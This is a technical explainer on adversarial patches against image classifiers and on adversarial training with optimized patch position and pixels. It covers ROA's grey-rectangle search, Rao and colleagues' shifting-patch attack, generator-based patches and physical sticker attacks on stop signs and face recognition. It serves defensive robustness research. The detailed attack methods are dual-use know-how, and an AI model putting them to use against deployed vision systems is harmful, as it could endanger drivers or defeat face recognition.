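# Adversarial training of image classifiers on patches with optimized position and content

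## Adversarial patches and adversarial training

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "stop sign" or "banana". An adversarial patch is a small contiguous region of the picture whose pixels an attacker has replaced to make the classifier return the wrong label. Anyone can print such a patch and stick it on a real object, so patches are a practical concern for face recognition and for cars that read traffic signs. Adversarial training is a defense in which the developer, at every training step, computes attacks against the model's current weights and trains the model on the attacked images.

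An attacker using a patch can choose its position in the image and its pixels. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, and Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, trained classifiers on patches whose position and pixels an algorithm had chosen to mislead the classifier as much as it could. Optimizing the pixels is routine, but searching for the position is awkward and takes extra computation, so it matters how much the search improves robustness.

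### How gradients pick the pixels

A classifier takes in an image as an array of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network uses its weights, which are set during training, to turn these numbers into a probability for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest probability. Below, f(x; w) is the output for image x with weights w, and y is the true class. The cross-entropy loss, L(f(x; w), y), is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to y. It is close to 0 when that probability is close to 1, and about 4.6 when the probability is 0.01.

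Training uses gradients to lower the loss. The gradient with respect to the weights gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The training program moves every weight a little in the opposite direction and repeats this over many images. Evaluating the network once takes a forward pass, and computing the gradients takes a backward pass as well. An attack also uses gradients. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) explain in their lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, that the attacker keeps the weights fixed, takes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and changes the pixel values to raise the loss.

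Most early work on such attacks allowed only faint changes, spread over the whole image. The threat model (the limits on the attacker) typically let each pixel change by at most a small amount ε, such as 8 of the 255 brightness levels. The lecture notes use a linear model to show why this can be enough. If the output is a sum of weights times pixels, shifting every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Each contribution is tiny, but a 224 × 224 colour image has about 150,000 of them.

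An attacker using an adversarial patch can set the pixels inside it to any valid image value but cannot change any pixels outside it. These limits suit attacks with printed patches, because someone who puts a sticker on a sign has no control over the background of the photograph, and a camera may not register very faint changes.

### Four early attacks

In the first well-known attack of this kind, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (*Accessorize to a Crime*, 2016) wore printed eyeglass frames with optimized colours in front of face-recognition networks whose weights they knew. Three wearers each avoided correct recognition at least 80% of the time. Impersonating a specific person was less reliable. One wearer passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of attempts, but another passed as the actor Clive Owen in only 16.13%.

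*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov et al., 2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The paper's classifier labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in every image taken from fixed positions and in 84.8% of the sampled video frames from a moving car. The attack worked better with the stickers in some places than in others, and the paper used a rough method to find good places. It first optimized a change over the whole surface of the sign, with a penalty that favoured changing few pixels, then placed the stickers where the changes gathered and optimized again. This was already a position search, though a person did part of it by eye.

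The frames and the stickers were each made for one face or one object. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) made a patch that works on pictures the attacker has never seen. At each optimization step, they pasted the patch into a random photograph at a random position, size and rotation, and adjusted its pixels to raise the average probability of the class "toaster". A network classified a banana as "banana" with 97% confidence, but as "toaster" with 99% confidence when the printed patch was placed beside it.

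Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) asked in *LaVAN* how small a patch could be if it had to stay off the main object. They placed squares of 42 × 42 pixels near the corners of 299 × 299 images, covering about 2% of the area. When they optimized the patch for a single image and allowed pixel values outside the normal range, 98% of trials produced a wrong label. But shifting the finished patch by a single pixel brought the original label back with high confidence. Patches optimized over random images and positions, as Brown and colleagues had done, still worked when moved. Averaged over 14 such patches and 100 new images, they removed the original label at 97% of the positions in an image. With pixel values inside the normal range and the patch in the bottom right corner, the original label was removed in 78.9% of new images. The importance of position therefore depends a good deal on how the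 attacker optimized the pixels.

Both training methods use digital images with the patch pasted in by software. A real sticker also has to fool the classifier after being printed, and under different lighting and viewpoints. Wu and colleagues therefore regard accuracy against simulated stickers as a lower bound on accuracy against real ones, which seems fair if the simulated attack is strong.

### The patched image and the training objective

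Two arrays of the same size as the image describe a patch. The mask m holds 1 at every pixel the patch covers and 0 elsewhere, so it fixes the position, size and shape. The array d holds the patch's pixel values. The patched image is

`(1 - m) * x + m * d`

where * multiplies the arrays entry by entry. Where m is 0 the original pixel survives, and where m is 1 the pixel of d replaces it. The threat model limits both arrays. In the experiments of Rao and colleagues, for example, the ones in m form a square that must stay clear of the central 10 × 10 pixels of a 32 × 32 image, so that the patch does not hide the object itself, and d must lie between 0 and 1.

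Adversarial training then looks for the weights that do best against the worst allowed patch:

`min over w of the average over (x, y) of [ max over m, d of L(f((1 - m) * x + m * d; w), y) ]`

The min-max form comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which applied it to faint changes across the whole image. The inner maximization is an attack on a single image, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the attacked images. The developer draws a batch of images, computes a patch for each that raises the model's loss under its current weights, takes one gradient step on the weights using the patched images, and repeats with the next batch. Rao and colleagues add a second term, the loss on unpatched images, so that the model also stays accurate on those.

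Danskin's theorem justifies that gradient step. Under suitable conditions, the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient of the function at the point where the maximum lies, so one can find the worst patch first and then treat it as a constant. Neural networks do not meet the theorem's convexity condition, although the method works well in practice. The theorem also assumes that the attack has found the true maximum. If the attack misses a much worse patch, because of poor pixels or a poor position, the model trains on an easier problem than the one the threat model defines.

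### Optimizing pixels and searching for a position

For the pixels, the standard tool is projected gradient descent (PGD). With the mask in place, the attacker fills d with random values and repeats one update:

`d ← clip(d + a * m * sign(gradient of L with respect to d), 0, 1)`

Each repetition takes a forward pass to get the loss and a backward pass to get the gradient. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so every pixel value in the patch moves by the same step a in whichever direction raises the loss. Multiplying by m leaves pixels outside the patch unchanged. Clipping, the "projection" in the name, returns any value below 0 or above 1 to the allowed range. The word "descent" is a holdover, since the attacker increases the loss. For faint whole-image changes, the procedure differs only in the clipping, which keeps each pixel value within ε of its original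 value.

PGD can get stuck on a local maximum, a patch that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. A common remedy is to run it again from a new random starting point. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points on each of ten images, five handwritten digits and five small photographs. The final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that for faint changes one run is nearly as good as another. However, those attacks did not have to choose a position, so the result is weak evidence about patches that start in different corners of an image.

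The mask m cannot be optimized with gradients in the same way. Its entries are 0 or 1, and the ones must form a block of fixed size. The derivative with respect to a single entry describes making one pixel of the patch slightly more transparent, which the threat model does not permit. Moving the block one pixel to the right switches on a column of entries at one edge, switches off a column at the other, and shifts all the values of d along with it. No gradient describes this discrete change, so the attacker has to try positions and compare the losses.

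Trying every position takes a lot of computation. A patch of 8 × 8 pixels fits into a 32 × 32 image in 625 places, so running 50 steps of PGD at each would take 31,250 forward and backward passes for one image at one step of training. On larger images, even a search without pixel optimization takes many passes. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) tested ten ready-made patches at every second pixel of 50,000 photographs, at three sizes, which took more than 100 million forward passes. Wu and colleagues reduce the computation by choosing the position with a plain grey rectangle before they run PGD, and Rao and colleagues by moving the patch a few pixels at a time while PGD is running.

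Neither shortcut is sure to find the worst position, because position and pixels depend on each other. *LaVAN*'s one-pixel shift is an extreme case of this dependence. *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2022) objects to the method of Rao and colleagues on these grounds, arguing that pixels optimized in one spot tend to suit the area around it, so a search that alternates between pixels and position explores only a small part of the image.

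An attack can get a usable gradient for a patch's position by treating the position as part of a continuous geometric transformation. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) does this to attack drones guided by neural networks, using gradients to update the transformation and the patch's pixels together at each step. Because the gradient gives only the local slope, it can move a patch towards a better spot nearby but can't guarantee that the patch reaches the best spot in the image.

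Placing the patch at random instead of maximizing over m takes much less computation. The model then trains on the worst pixels at an average position rather than at the worst position. Random placement eventually covers the whole image, but the model rarely sees the positions where the patch is most effective, so Rao and colleagues thought a search was worth the extra computation.

### Kinds of patch and measures of success

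The patch in the training objective is image-specific because the attacker computes m and d afresh for every picture. A universal patch, like the toaster sticker, uses the same pixels on many pictures. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier returns one chosen wrong class, while an untargeted attack succeeds if it returns any wrong class. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) covers both of these distinctions and a third, between white-box attackers, who have the network's weights and gradients, and black-box attackers, who have no access to its inner workings.

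Rao and colleagues train on image-specific, untargeted, white-box patches. This combination is the hardest for the defender, since the attacker can tailor everything about the patch to the image and any misclassification counts as a success. They also cite earlier evidence that training on image-specific patches helps against universal ones. Image-specific patches are better understood as a stress test than as a realistic attack, because someone who sticks a patch on a sign cannot recompute it for each frame that a passing camera records. Work on deployed patches still assumes a fixed patch. For example, *AdvScene* (2026) tests how well a patch that the attacker optimized once still works as distance and viewpoint change.

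Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack, and robust error is 100% minus that share. Attack success rate usually has a smaller denominator. Eykholt and colleagues count only images that the classifier labels correctly without the stickers, which excludes mistakes the model would have made anyway. If a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly, and an untargeted attack makes it misclassify 45 of those while the other ten stay wrong, clean accuracy is 90%, robust accuracy is 45%, robust error is 55% and attack success rate is 50%.

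An attack's success rate also depends on whether it must produce a specific wrong label or any wrong label. In one test with a right-turn sign, Eykholt and colleagues report a targeted success rate of 73.33% (11 of 15 images). The classifier gave the other four images a different wrong label, so the untargeted success rate was 100%.

Robust accuracy is measured against a specific attack, and a stronger attack within the same threat model may lower it. Certified robust accuracy avoids this problem by counting only the images for which a proof shows that no allowed patch can cause a misclassification.

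When Wu and colleagues began, adversarial training on faint changes was the obvious defense to try, but it did poorly against stickers. On 40 images of stop signs, a 1,000-step sticker attack reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy to 25% and that of the best model trained on faint changes to 42.5%. The same model had 86.76% accuracy on traffic signs against the faint changes it was trained for, when each pixel could move by up to 8 brightness levels. Wu and colleagues therefore attributed the poor result to a mismatch between the training attack and the real threat, and looked for an attack that resembles a sticker.

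## Choosing the position first: the rectangular occlusion attack

Wu and colleagues settled on the rectangular occlusion attack (ROA). The attacker has one rectangle of a fixed size, may place it anywhere in the image, and may change every pixel value inside it by up to 255 brightness levels, which allows any colour. Real attacks differ in some ways, since eyeglass frames are not rectangular and a sticker can only go on something solid. But like ROA, most of them make strong changes within a small connected area whose position the attacker picks. In one example, a network labels a photograph of the actor A. J. Buckley as Aaron Tveit after an optimized rectangle of 100 × 50 pixels is added.

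The rectangle may cover the object itself, unlike the patches of Rao and colleagues, so an ROA can succeed by hiding important parts of the object as well as by adding misleading content.

The attack has two stages: a position search with a plain grey rectangle, then PGD on the pixels at the chosen position.

### Sliding a grey rectangle over the image

The exhaustive version of the attack goes as follows for one image:

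1. Place a uniformly grey rectangle in the top left corner, run a forward pass and record the loss.
2. Move the rectangle by a fixed number of pixels, called the stride, and record the loss again. Continue row by row until the rectangle has crossed the whole image.
3. Keep the position with the highest loss.
4. Run PGD on the pixels inside the rectangle at that position.

In the notation of the training objective, with mid-grey equal to 0.5, the two stages are

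`m1 = the mask m, among the positions tried, that maximizes L(f((1 - m) * x + m * 0.5; w), y)`

`d1 = the pixel values d that maximize L(f((1 - m1) * x + m1 * d; w), y)`

The objective requires maximizing over m and d together, but the first stage fixes d at grey, so it needs only forward passes.

If the image is n pixels wide, the rectangle k pixels wide and the stride s, the rectangle has (n − k)/s + 1 positions along that side, with the fraction rounded down. A 7 × 7 rectangle on a 32 × 32 traffic sign at stride 2 has 13 positions along each side, or 169 in all. The two-stage attack then takes 169 forward passes and, with a typical PGD run, 30 PGD steps. Running PGD in full at every position would take 169 × 30 = 5,070 steps. A backward pass needs roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so one PGD step needs about as much as three forward passes. The two-stage attack is therefore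 equivalent to about 259 forward passes and the full search to about 15,210, nearly 60 times as many.

Larger images need a coarser stride. A 70 × 70 rectangle on a 224 × 224 face photograph has 961 positions at stride 5, compared with 24,025 at stride 1. But 961 forward passes take about as much computation as 320 PGD steps, so at this image size most of the computation goes into finding the position rather than optimizing the pixels.

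Skipping positions probably does little harm to the search. At stride 5, nearly every possible position is within two pixels, horizontally and vertically, of one the search tries, and a 70 × 70 rectangle shifted sideways by two pixels still hides 97% of the same area. The finished patches in *LaVAN* were sensitive to one-pixel shifts, but that is less of a worry here because in an ROA, PGD fits the pixels to the position after the search has chosen it. With these settings, though, the rectangle never reaches the last four rows and columns of the face photograph, or the last row and column of the sign.

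### Using the gradient to shorten the search

Wu and colleagues also give a faster variant, which uses the gradient to discard most positions before any grey rectangle is tried. The attacker runs one forward and one backward pass on the unpatched image to get g, the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value. Each candidate rectangle R then receives a score, the sum of the squared gradients inside it:

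`S(R) = sum of g_i² over all pixel values i inside R`

The attacker keeps the C positions with the highest scores, tries the grey rectangle only there, and runs PGD at the one with the highest loss. This reduces the number of grey rectangles that need a forward pass from 961 to 30 for faces (C = 30) and from 169 to 10 for traffic signs (C = 10). Computing the scores takes only additions, because the single backward pass has already supplied the gradient for the whole image.

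If the attacker changes the pixel values inside R by small amounts v_i, the loss rises by approximately the sum of g_i v_i. Among all changes of the same length r (the square root of the sum of the squared v_i), the one that points along the gradient raises the loss most, by about r times the square root of S(R). Ranking rectangles by S therefore ranks them by how much a small, well-chosen change inside them could raise the loss.

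The approximation is meant for small changes, so it can fail badly when a patch replaces every pixel in a region. The network may barely respond to faint changes in one part of the image and still misclassify the image when that part is removed or replaced. The highest-scoring rectangles also tend to lie close together. Two neighbouring 70 × 70 rectangles at stride 5 share 93% of their pixels, so their scores are usually similar, and the 30 candidates may all surround a single sensitive spot. Requiring a minimum distance between candidates would make them more varied.

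In practice, the gradient variant seems nearly as effective as the exhaustive search. Li and Ji (2021), in *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack*, tested both against undefended classifiers on faces, traffic signs and ImageNet, using targeted and untargeted attacks with four patch sizes from 1% to 10% of the pixels. Across all 24 comparisons, the success rates differed by at most 2.2 percentage points. That gap occurred with untargeted patches covering 2% of a face image, where the exhaustive search succeeded on 64.5% of images and the gradient variant on 62.3%.

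Li and Ji also timed the attacks on 470 face images, with 50 optimization steps per image. PGD without position search took 108 seconds. ROA took 249 seconds with exhaustive search and 129 seconds with the gradient variant, so choosing candidates with the gradient cut the time for the whole attack by nearly half.

These times do not fit the pass counts very well. If 961 forward passes take as much computation as 320 PGD steps, the exhaustive search should have taken over six times as long as the 50 steps of PGD, but it took only 1.3 times as long. This may be because a graphics processor can evaluate many grey rectangles at once, while PGD steps must run one after another. Pass counts are useful for comparing attacks in theory, but the actual time depends a good deal on the program and the machine.

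Adversarial training repeats this computation for every attacked image on each pass through the data. At the speeds Li and Ji measured, attacking each of their 3,178 training faces once would take about 28 minutes with exhaustive search and 15 minutes with the gradient variant, not counting updates to the model's weights.

### Whether grey finds the right place

The main objection to ROA is that the worst place for a grey rectangle may not be the worst place for an optimized patch. Li and Ji cite this, along with the computation ROA requires, as a reason to choose position and pixels together. An optimized patch can do damage by hiding what lies beneath it and by adding features of another class, while a grey rectangle mostly tests the effect of hiding.

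Suppose an attacker tries four positions on a picture of a speed limit sign, and the classifier chooses among 16 kinds of sign. The numbers below are invented.

| Position | Loss with grey | Loss after PGD | Probability of the true class after PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the digits | 0.45 | 0.60 | 55% |
| Top edge of the sign | 0.30 | 0.85 | 43% |
| Left edge of the sign | 0.10 | 3.00 | 5% |
| Corner of the background | 0.05 | 0.20 | 82% |

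ROA places the patch over the digits, because grey does the most harm there. PGD then raises the loss to 0.60, which leaves the true class with a probability of 55%, so the classifier is still correct. At the left edge, grey hides almost nothing important, but the network is very sensitive to patterns there. PGD at that position would lower the true class's probability to 5%. The other 15 classes would share the remaining 95%, so at least one would be more probable than the true class and the classifier would be wrong.

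A robustness test would count this image as correctly classified even though a successful patch exists. In training, the model would be trained on a patch over the digits and learn little about the left edge. The gradient variant might rank the left edge highly but could still choose the position over the digits, because it also uses the grey rectangle to choose among the C candidates.

It is less clear how often this happens on real images. Li and Ji built a generator, a second neural network that looks at an image and outputs a patch's pixels and position together. With patches covering 2% of a face, the generator fooled the classifier on 76.4% of images, compared with 64.5% for ROA with exhaustive search. On traffic signs at the same patch size, the difference was only 1.1 points, and with patches covering 10% of a face, both attacks succeeded on more than 99% of images. If poor positions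 limit ROA's success, the effect is largest for small patches on faces.

Even the gap on faces may not come from position, since the generator also produces its pixels by a different method. Li and Ji trained versions of it with the patch at one fixed position for every face, and the best of these succeeded on 73.9% of images. The most effective fixed positions were around the eyes. So one shared position did better than the positions ROA chose for each face. Either the search with a grey rectangle often led to positions worse than the eyes, or the generator's pixels were better than those from 50 steps of optimization. A direct test would run the same PGD at every position and compare the final loss at the position chosen with the grey rectangle to the losses elsewhere. For a face, that takes 48,050 PGD steps, which is too many for training but manageable for a few dozen images.

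Grey should be a decent guide to position when the rectangle can go anywhere, because much of the damage a patch does to a face or a sign may come simply from covering the eyes or the digits, and the grey search measures this directly. The search also guarantees a minimum attack strength, which starting at a random position does not. If PGD starts from the grey rectangle and the attacker keeps the best patch found along the way, the final loss cannot be lower than the highest loss the grey search recorded.

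The shortcut also does less harm in training than in testing. The attacker repeats the search with the model's current weights, so once the model can classify images with a rectangle over the digits, the grey rectangle is likely to cause the highest loss somewhere else. Over many passes through the data, the model should be trained on patches in a range of damaging positions, even if each one is only approximately the worst. Training on ROA did make classifiers much more robust to eyeglass frames and stickers. But the search could miss a position throughout training if grey is harmless there and an optimized pattern is dangerous, and the same search would miss it again in testing.

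*InfraQR* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) still uses the grey search. It attacks models that match infrared pictures to written labels, using patches that cover less than 3% of the picture and lie along its border. Li, Han and colleagues try a grey square at 16 places on the border, keep the place where it most weakens the match with the correct label, and then optimize a pattern there for up to 1,000 steps. They argue that optimizing position and pattern together would add complexity and make it harder to compare patch designs fairly. Grey suits this comparison because it favours no particular design, and the three other attacks they test use the same positions.

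The resulting attack reduced one model's accuracy from 98.67% to 0.70%, though another model still classified 62.40% of the pictures correctly. A position chosen with a grey rectangle can therefore be good enough for a very strong attack, even at the border of the picture, where the rectangle usually hides little. Li and colleagues did not compare these positions with random ones, so it is unclear whether the search was responsible.

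A grey rectangle is probably a poorer guide to position for targeted attacks. Covering part of an image may remove the evidence for the correct label, but it doesn't push the model toward a particular wrong one. The success rates that Li and Ji report are consistent with this on two of their three datasets. On traffic signs and ImageNet, with patches of up to 5% of the pixels, ROA with exhaustive search did better than *LaVAN*, which does not search for a position, in untargeted attacks but worse in targeted ones. On faces, ROA did better in both. This weakness matters little for the adversarial training described here, which uses untargeted attacks.

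An attacker can rank positions by optimizing a patch for a few steps at each, which avoids relying on a grey rectangle and takes less computation than running PGD in full everywhere. *InfraPatch* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this in targeted attacks on infrared models, trying to make each model report a giraffe that is not there. The attack draws five random positions, optimizes a grayscale patch for ten steps at each, and stops if one of them already succeeds. Otherwise it continues at the position with the lowest loss for up to 290 steps. The loss here measures the distance from the attacker's chosen answer, so a lower loss means a stronger attack.

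Compared with optimizing at one random position, this raised the success rate from 88.48% to 95.15% on a classification model and from 75.67% to 86.00% on a captioning model. On a third model, which answers yes-or-no questions, one random position already succeeded 99.88% of the time. The comparison somewhat favors the search, which could use up to 340 steps rather than the 300 used at one random position, and had five chances to find an easy position. Unoptimized grayscale patches of the same size never produced the giraffe. They may still have affected the models' answers, as Hu and colleagues point out, and a patch that fails outright might still help to rank positions.

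Running the short trials at all 169 positions on a traffic sign, with ten PGD steps each, would take 1,690 steps, compared with 30 for the whole pixel stage of ROA. Restricting the trials to the ten positions with the highest gradient scores would reduce this to 100 steps, and the final choice of position would no longer depend on a grey rectangle. Rao and colleagues abandon the two-stage split and move the patch while optimizing its pixels.

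## Optimizing position and pixels together

Rao and colleagues' attack starts with random pixels at a random position. It then alternates between updating the pixels with a gradient step and testing whether moving the patch slightly raises the loss. Each test uses the patch's current pixels instead of a grey rectangle.

### The algorithm line by line

For one image, a run of T steps goes as follows:

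1. Fill the pixel array d with random values between 0 and 1.
2. Place the square mask m at a random position that does not overlap the centre of the image.
3. Paste the patch into the image, run a forward pass and record the loss l.
4. Run a backward pass and take one PGD step, moving each pixel value in the patch by a in the direction of its gradient's sign and clipping the result.
5. Shift the patch by s pixels in one or more directions and run a forward pass for each shift. If the highest of these losses is above l, keep that shift. Otherwise leave the patch where it is.
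6. Return to step 3 until T steps are complete, then output the patch with the highest loss from the whole run.

Steps 3 and 4 are ordinary PGD, and step 5 is the position search. A shift has to move the values in d along with the mask, because moving only the mask would uncover entries of d that the attack had never optimized.

Rao and colleagues use patches of 8 × 8 pixels on 32 × 32 images. Of the 625 places where such a patch fits, 289 overlap the protected 10 × 10 centre, which leaves 336 positions in a ring around the border. In the commands published with their code, a is 0.1 for training and 0.05 for testing, so a pixel value can go from 0 to 1 in ten steps of a training attack. They set s to 2 and run each training attack for 25 steps, so the patch can travel at most 50 pixels, just enough to get from one corner to the opposite one (24 pixels across and 24 down).

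Step 5 has two versions. Full search tries all four directions (up, down, left and right) and needs four extra forward passes per step. Random search picks one direction at random and needs one extra pass. According to Rao and colleagues, full search multiplies the number of forward passes by 5 and random search by 2. Total computation grows by a smaller factor, because every step also includes a backward pass, counted here as two forward passes.

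| Position search | Forward passes per step | Backward passes per step | Total per step, in forward passes | Total for 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 3 | 75 |
| Random | 2 | 1 | 4 | 100 |
| Full | 5 | 1 | 7 | 175 |

By this count, full search takes about 2.3 times as much computation as PGD at a fixed position, and random search about 1.3 times as much. With 30 pixel steps on a traffic sign, full search takes the equivalent of 210 forward passes and random search 120. ROA takes about 259 with exhaustive search, and its gradient variant takes about 103.

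Random search saves computation by testing 25 moves in a training attack instead of 100. If only one direction would raise the loss, the search has a one in four chance of drawing it at each step.

### One step with numbers

Suppose the patch's top left corner is at row 12 and column 3, counting from 0. The patch then covers columns 3 to 10, and the protected centre begins at column 11. The loss l is 1.20. The attacker updates the pixels and tries the four moves, with these invented results:

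| Move | Loss with the updated pixels | Does the threat model allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1.42 | Yes |
| Left | 1.31 | Yes |
| Right | 1.15 | No, it would cover part of the centre |
| Down | 1.05 | Yes |

Moving the patch up or moving it left gives a loss above 1.20. Full search moves the patch up to row 10 because that direction gives the highest loss. Random search would move the patch only if it drew up or left.

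### Two weaknesses in the pseudocode

In Rao and colleagues' published pseudocode, the attack picks the best direction first and only then checks whether the move would cover the centre. If the move to the right had given a loss of 1.70, it would have been the best of the four, but the check would have rejected it and the patch would have stayed where it was. The attack would not have tried the second-best move, even though moving up was allowed and had also raised the loss.

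This could happen often, because from 136 of the 336 allowed positions (40%), one of the four moves would cover part of the centre. Such a move may well give a high loss, since the object is usually in the middle of the picture and the patch would hide more of it. A patch next to the centre could then spend many steps trying to move into it instead of moving along the border. Dropping forbidden directions before comparing losses prevents this and saves a forward pass for each one. Random search considers only one direction at a time, so the order of the check does not affect the outcome, but a forbidden direction still wastes a forward pass if the check comes afterwards.

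The other weakness is that the attack compares losses from different pixels: the losses in step 5 use the updated pixels, but l uses the pixels from before the update. Suppose that in the example the pixel update alone would have raised the loss from 1.20 to 1.50. Moving up gives a loss of 1.42, which is more than 1.20, so the attack moves the patch, even though leaving it in place would have given a higher loss. The attack never computes the loss of 1.50, so it also cannot return the updated patch at its old position at the end of the run.

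The comparison therefore favours moving the patch. The bias is probably largest at the start of a run, when each pixel update raises the loss a lot, and fades as the pixels settle. One more forward pass per step, with the updated pixels at the old position, would make the comparison fair. Full search would then take the equivalent of eight forward passes per step instead of seven, and random search five instead of four. This might not make the attack stronger, because an early bias toward moving may carry the patch away from a poor starting position before the pixels have adapted to it.

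Both weaknesses are in the printed pseudocode, but the program that produced the published results may work differently. The commands published with the code set the stride, the protected region and the type of search, but they do not show when the program checks the centre or which loss it uses for comparison. An implementation based on the paper should include both corrections and a check for the edge of the image, which the pseudocode omits.

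### How the search gets stuck

A search that only accepts improvements among neighbouring positions will stop at a local maximum, even if a much better position lies further away. Suppose that with the pixels held fixed, a patch along the top edge of an image gives these losses:

| Column | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 |

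A patch that starts at column 0, 2 or 4 ends at column 2, because the loss is lower on both sides of that column. A patch that starts at column 6 or beyond ends at column 12, where the loss is nearly twice as high. Getting from column 2 to column 12 would require two moves that lower the loss.

In the real attack the pixels also change to suit the current position, so the longer a patch stays in one place, the less likely a neighbouring position is to give a higher loss. Most of the useful movement probably happens in the first few steps.

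The loss on real images seems to have several separate peaks. Wei, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches*, pasted a sticker with a fixed pattern at every point of a grid on 100 photographs of faces and recorded where it fooled the classifier. The successful positions formed clusters, which lay in similar places for four differently trained classifiers. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* reports similar hot spots on ordinary photographs. Both studies used patches with fixed pixels, so they show the effect of position alone. The peaks may be broader when the pixels adapt to each position.

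Rao and colleagues ran their attack 1,000 times from different starts, with ten steps per run, and mapped the patches' final positions. Against adversarially trained models, the patches gathered in particular places, many of which did not produce a wrong answer. One would expect this if the search often stops at poor local maxima. But a patch can move only 20 pixels in ten steps, so some runs may have ended before the patch reached any maximum.

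Restarts help with position as well as with pixels, because each run begins at a new random position. If a share p of starts leads to a successful patch, the chance that at least one of r independent runs finds one is

`1 - (1 - p)^r`

If each run has a 10% chance of finding a weak spot, three runs find it 27% of the time and 30 runs find it 96% of the time. If the chance is 1%, those figures fall to 3% and 26%, so even 30 runs would usually miss a weak spot that few starting points lead to.

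Restarts had a large effect in a test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Rao and colleagues attacked a model trained on randomly placed patches, using 100 pixel steps per run and leaving each patch at its random starting position. The robust error rose from 18.1% with three runs per image to 33.0% with 30. Restarts had mattered much less in the tests of Mądry and colleagues on faint changes. The change of position may explain the difference, but a restart also draws new pixels, and the two effects cannot be separated in this test.

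Restarts also make up for a limitation of the stride. If every move is exactly two pixels, a patch that starts in an even row can never reach an odd one, and the same is true of columns. A single run can therefore reach at most 88 of the 336 allowed positions. This probably does little harm, because nearly all the other positions are within a pixel or two of a reachable one and the optimization can adjust the patch's pixels to compensate. New starts also cover the remaining rows and columns.

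Thirty runs of 100 steps with full search take as much computation as 21,000 forward passes per image. Running 100 steps of PGD at all 336 positions would take about 100,800, almost five times as many. That is far too much for training but practical for testing a few hundred small images, and it would show how often the local search misses the worst position. In training, Rao and colleagues use a single run per attacked image. Each run starts from a new random position, so training still includes patches from many starting points.

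Wei and colleagues handle the separate peaks differently. They train a network to output a probability distribution over positions for each face, built from five bell-shaped clusters so that different clusters can settle on different weak regions. The training objective rewards both high loss and spread, since the distribution could otherwise shrink to a single point. They fix each cluster's weight at one fifth because one cluster tended to dominate when the weights could change. For adversarial training, they paste the patch at positions drawn from this distribution, so the classifier sees several weak regions of the same image. But their patch has a fixed pattern, so the method does not solve the problem of pixels adapting to one position.

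### A network that produces the patch

Li and Ji get rid of the step-by-step search at attack time, because the generator in their Generative Dynamic Patch Attack needs only a single forward pass per image. It has a shared encoder, which turns the image into a list of features, and two smaller networks that read those features. One of them outputs two coordinates and the other outputs the pixel values:

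`(tx, ty) = tanh(position output / β)`

`pattern = 0.5 * tanh(pixel output) + 0.5`

The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The coordinates therefore stay within fixed limits, with (0, 0) at the centre of the image, and the pixel values stay between 0 and 1 without clipping.

To train the generator, Li and Ji hold the classifier fixed and adjust the generator's weights to raise the classifier's loss on the patched images. This requires a gradient with respect to the patch's coordinates, which is unavailable when the patch moves in whole pixels. They get one from bilinear interpolation, which image editors also use to shift or resize a picture by a fraction of a pixel.

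A single row of pixels is enough to see how it works. If u_i is the value at column i and the row shifts to the right by a fraction t of a pixel, with t between 0 and 1, the new value is a weighted average of two neighbours:

`v_i = (1 - t) * u_i + t * u_(i-1)`

If a mask holds 1 in columns 10 to 13 and 0 elsewhere, shifting it right by 0.3 pixels lowers column 10 to 0.7, leaves columns 11 to 13 at 1, and raises column 14 to 0.3. The derivative of v_i with respect to t is u_(i−1) − u_i, which here is −1 at column 10, +1 at column 14 and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying each derivative by the loss gradient at the same pixel and adding up the products shows whether the loss rises or falls as the mask moves. The patch's pixel values shift by the same rule. In two dimensions, the average covers four neighbouring pixels instead of two.

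This gradient passes back through the coordinates into the generator's weights, so one backward pass improves both position and pixels. As in the drone attack described earlier, the gradient is only a local guide, and it may point the wrong way for moves of more than one pixel if the pattern changes sharply from pixel to pixel. The generator has the advantage of learning from thousands of images. If patches near the eyes work on most faces, it can learn to place a patch there on a new face without searching from a random starting position.

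A fractional position also leaves the edges of the patch slightly transparent, which a mask of zeros and ones does not allow. If the threat model requires such a mask, the attacker can round the final coordinates to whole pixels.

The attack's success depended heavily on the constant β. If the position output is 3,000, a β of 3,000 gives a coordinate of tanh(1), or about 0.76, while a β of 100 gives tanh(30), which is almost exactly 1. The curve is flat there, so the gradient is close to zero and the patch stays in a corner of the image. With patches covering 5% of a face, the attack succeeded on 15.6% of images at β = 100 and on 88.4% at β = 3,000, the value Li and Ji adopted.

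At β = 7,000 the coordinates hardly moved from their starting point and most patches stayed near the centre of the face, but the success rate was still 87.9%. The centre of a tightly cropped face is evidently a good place for a patch of this size, so the high success rate at β = 3,000 does not by itself show that the generator had learned to find weak spots.
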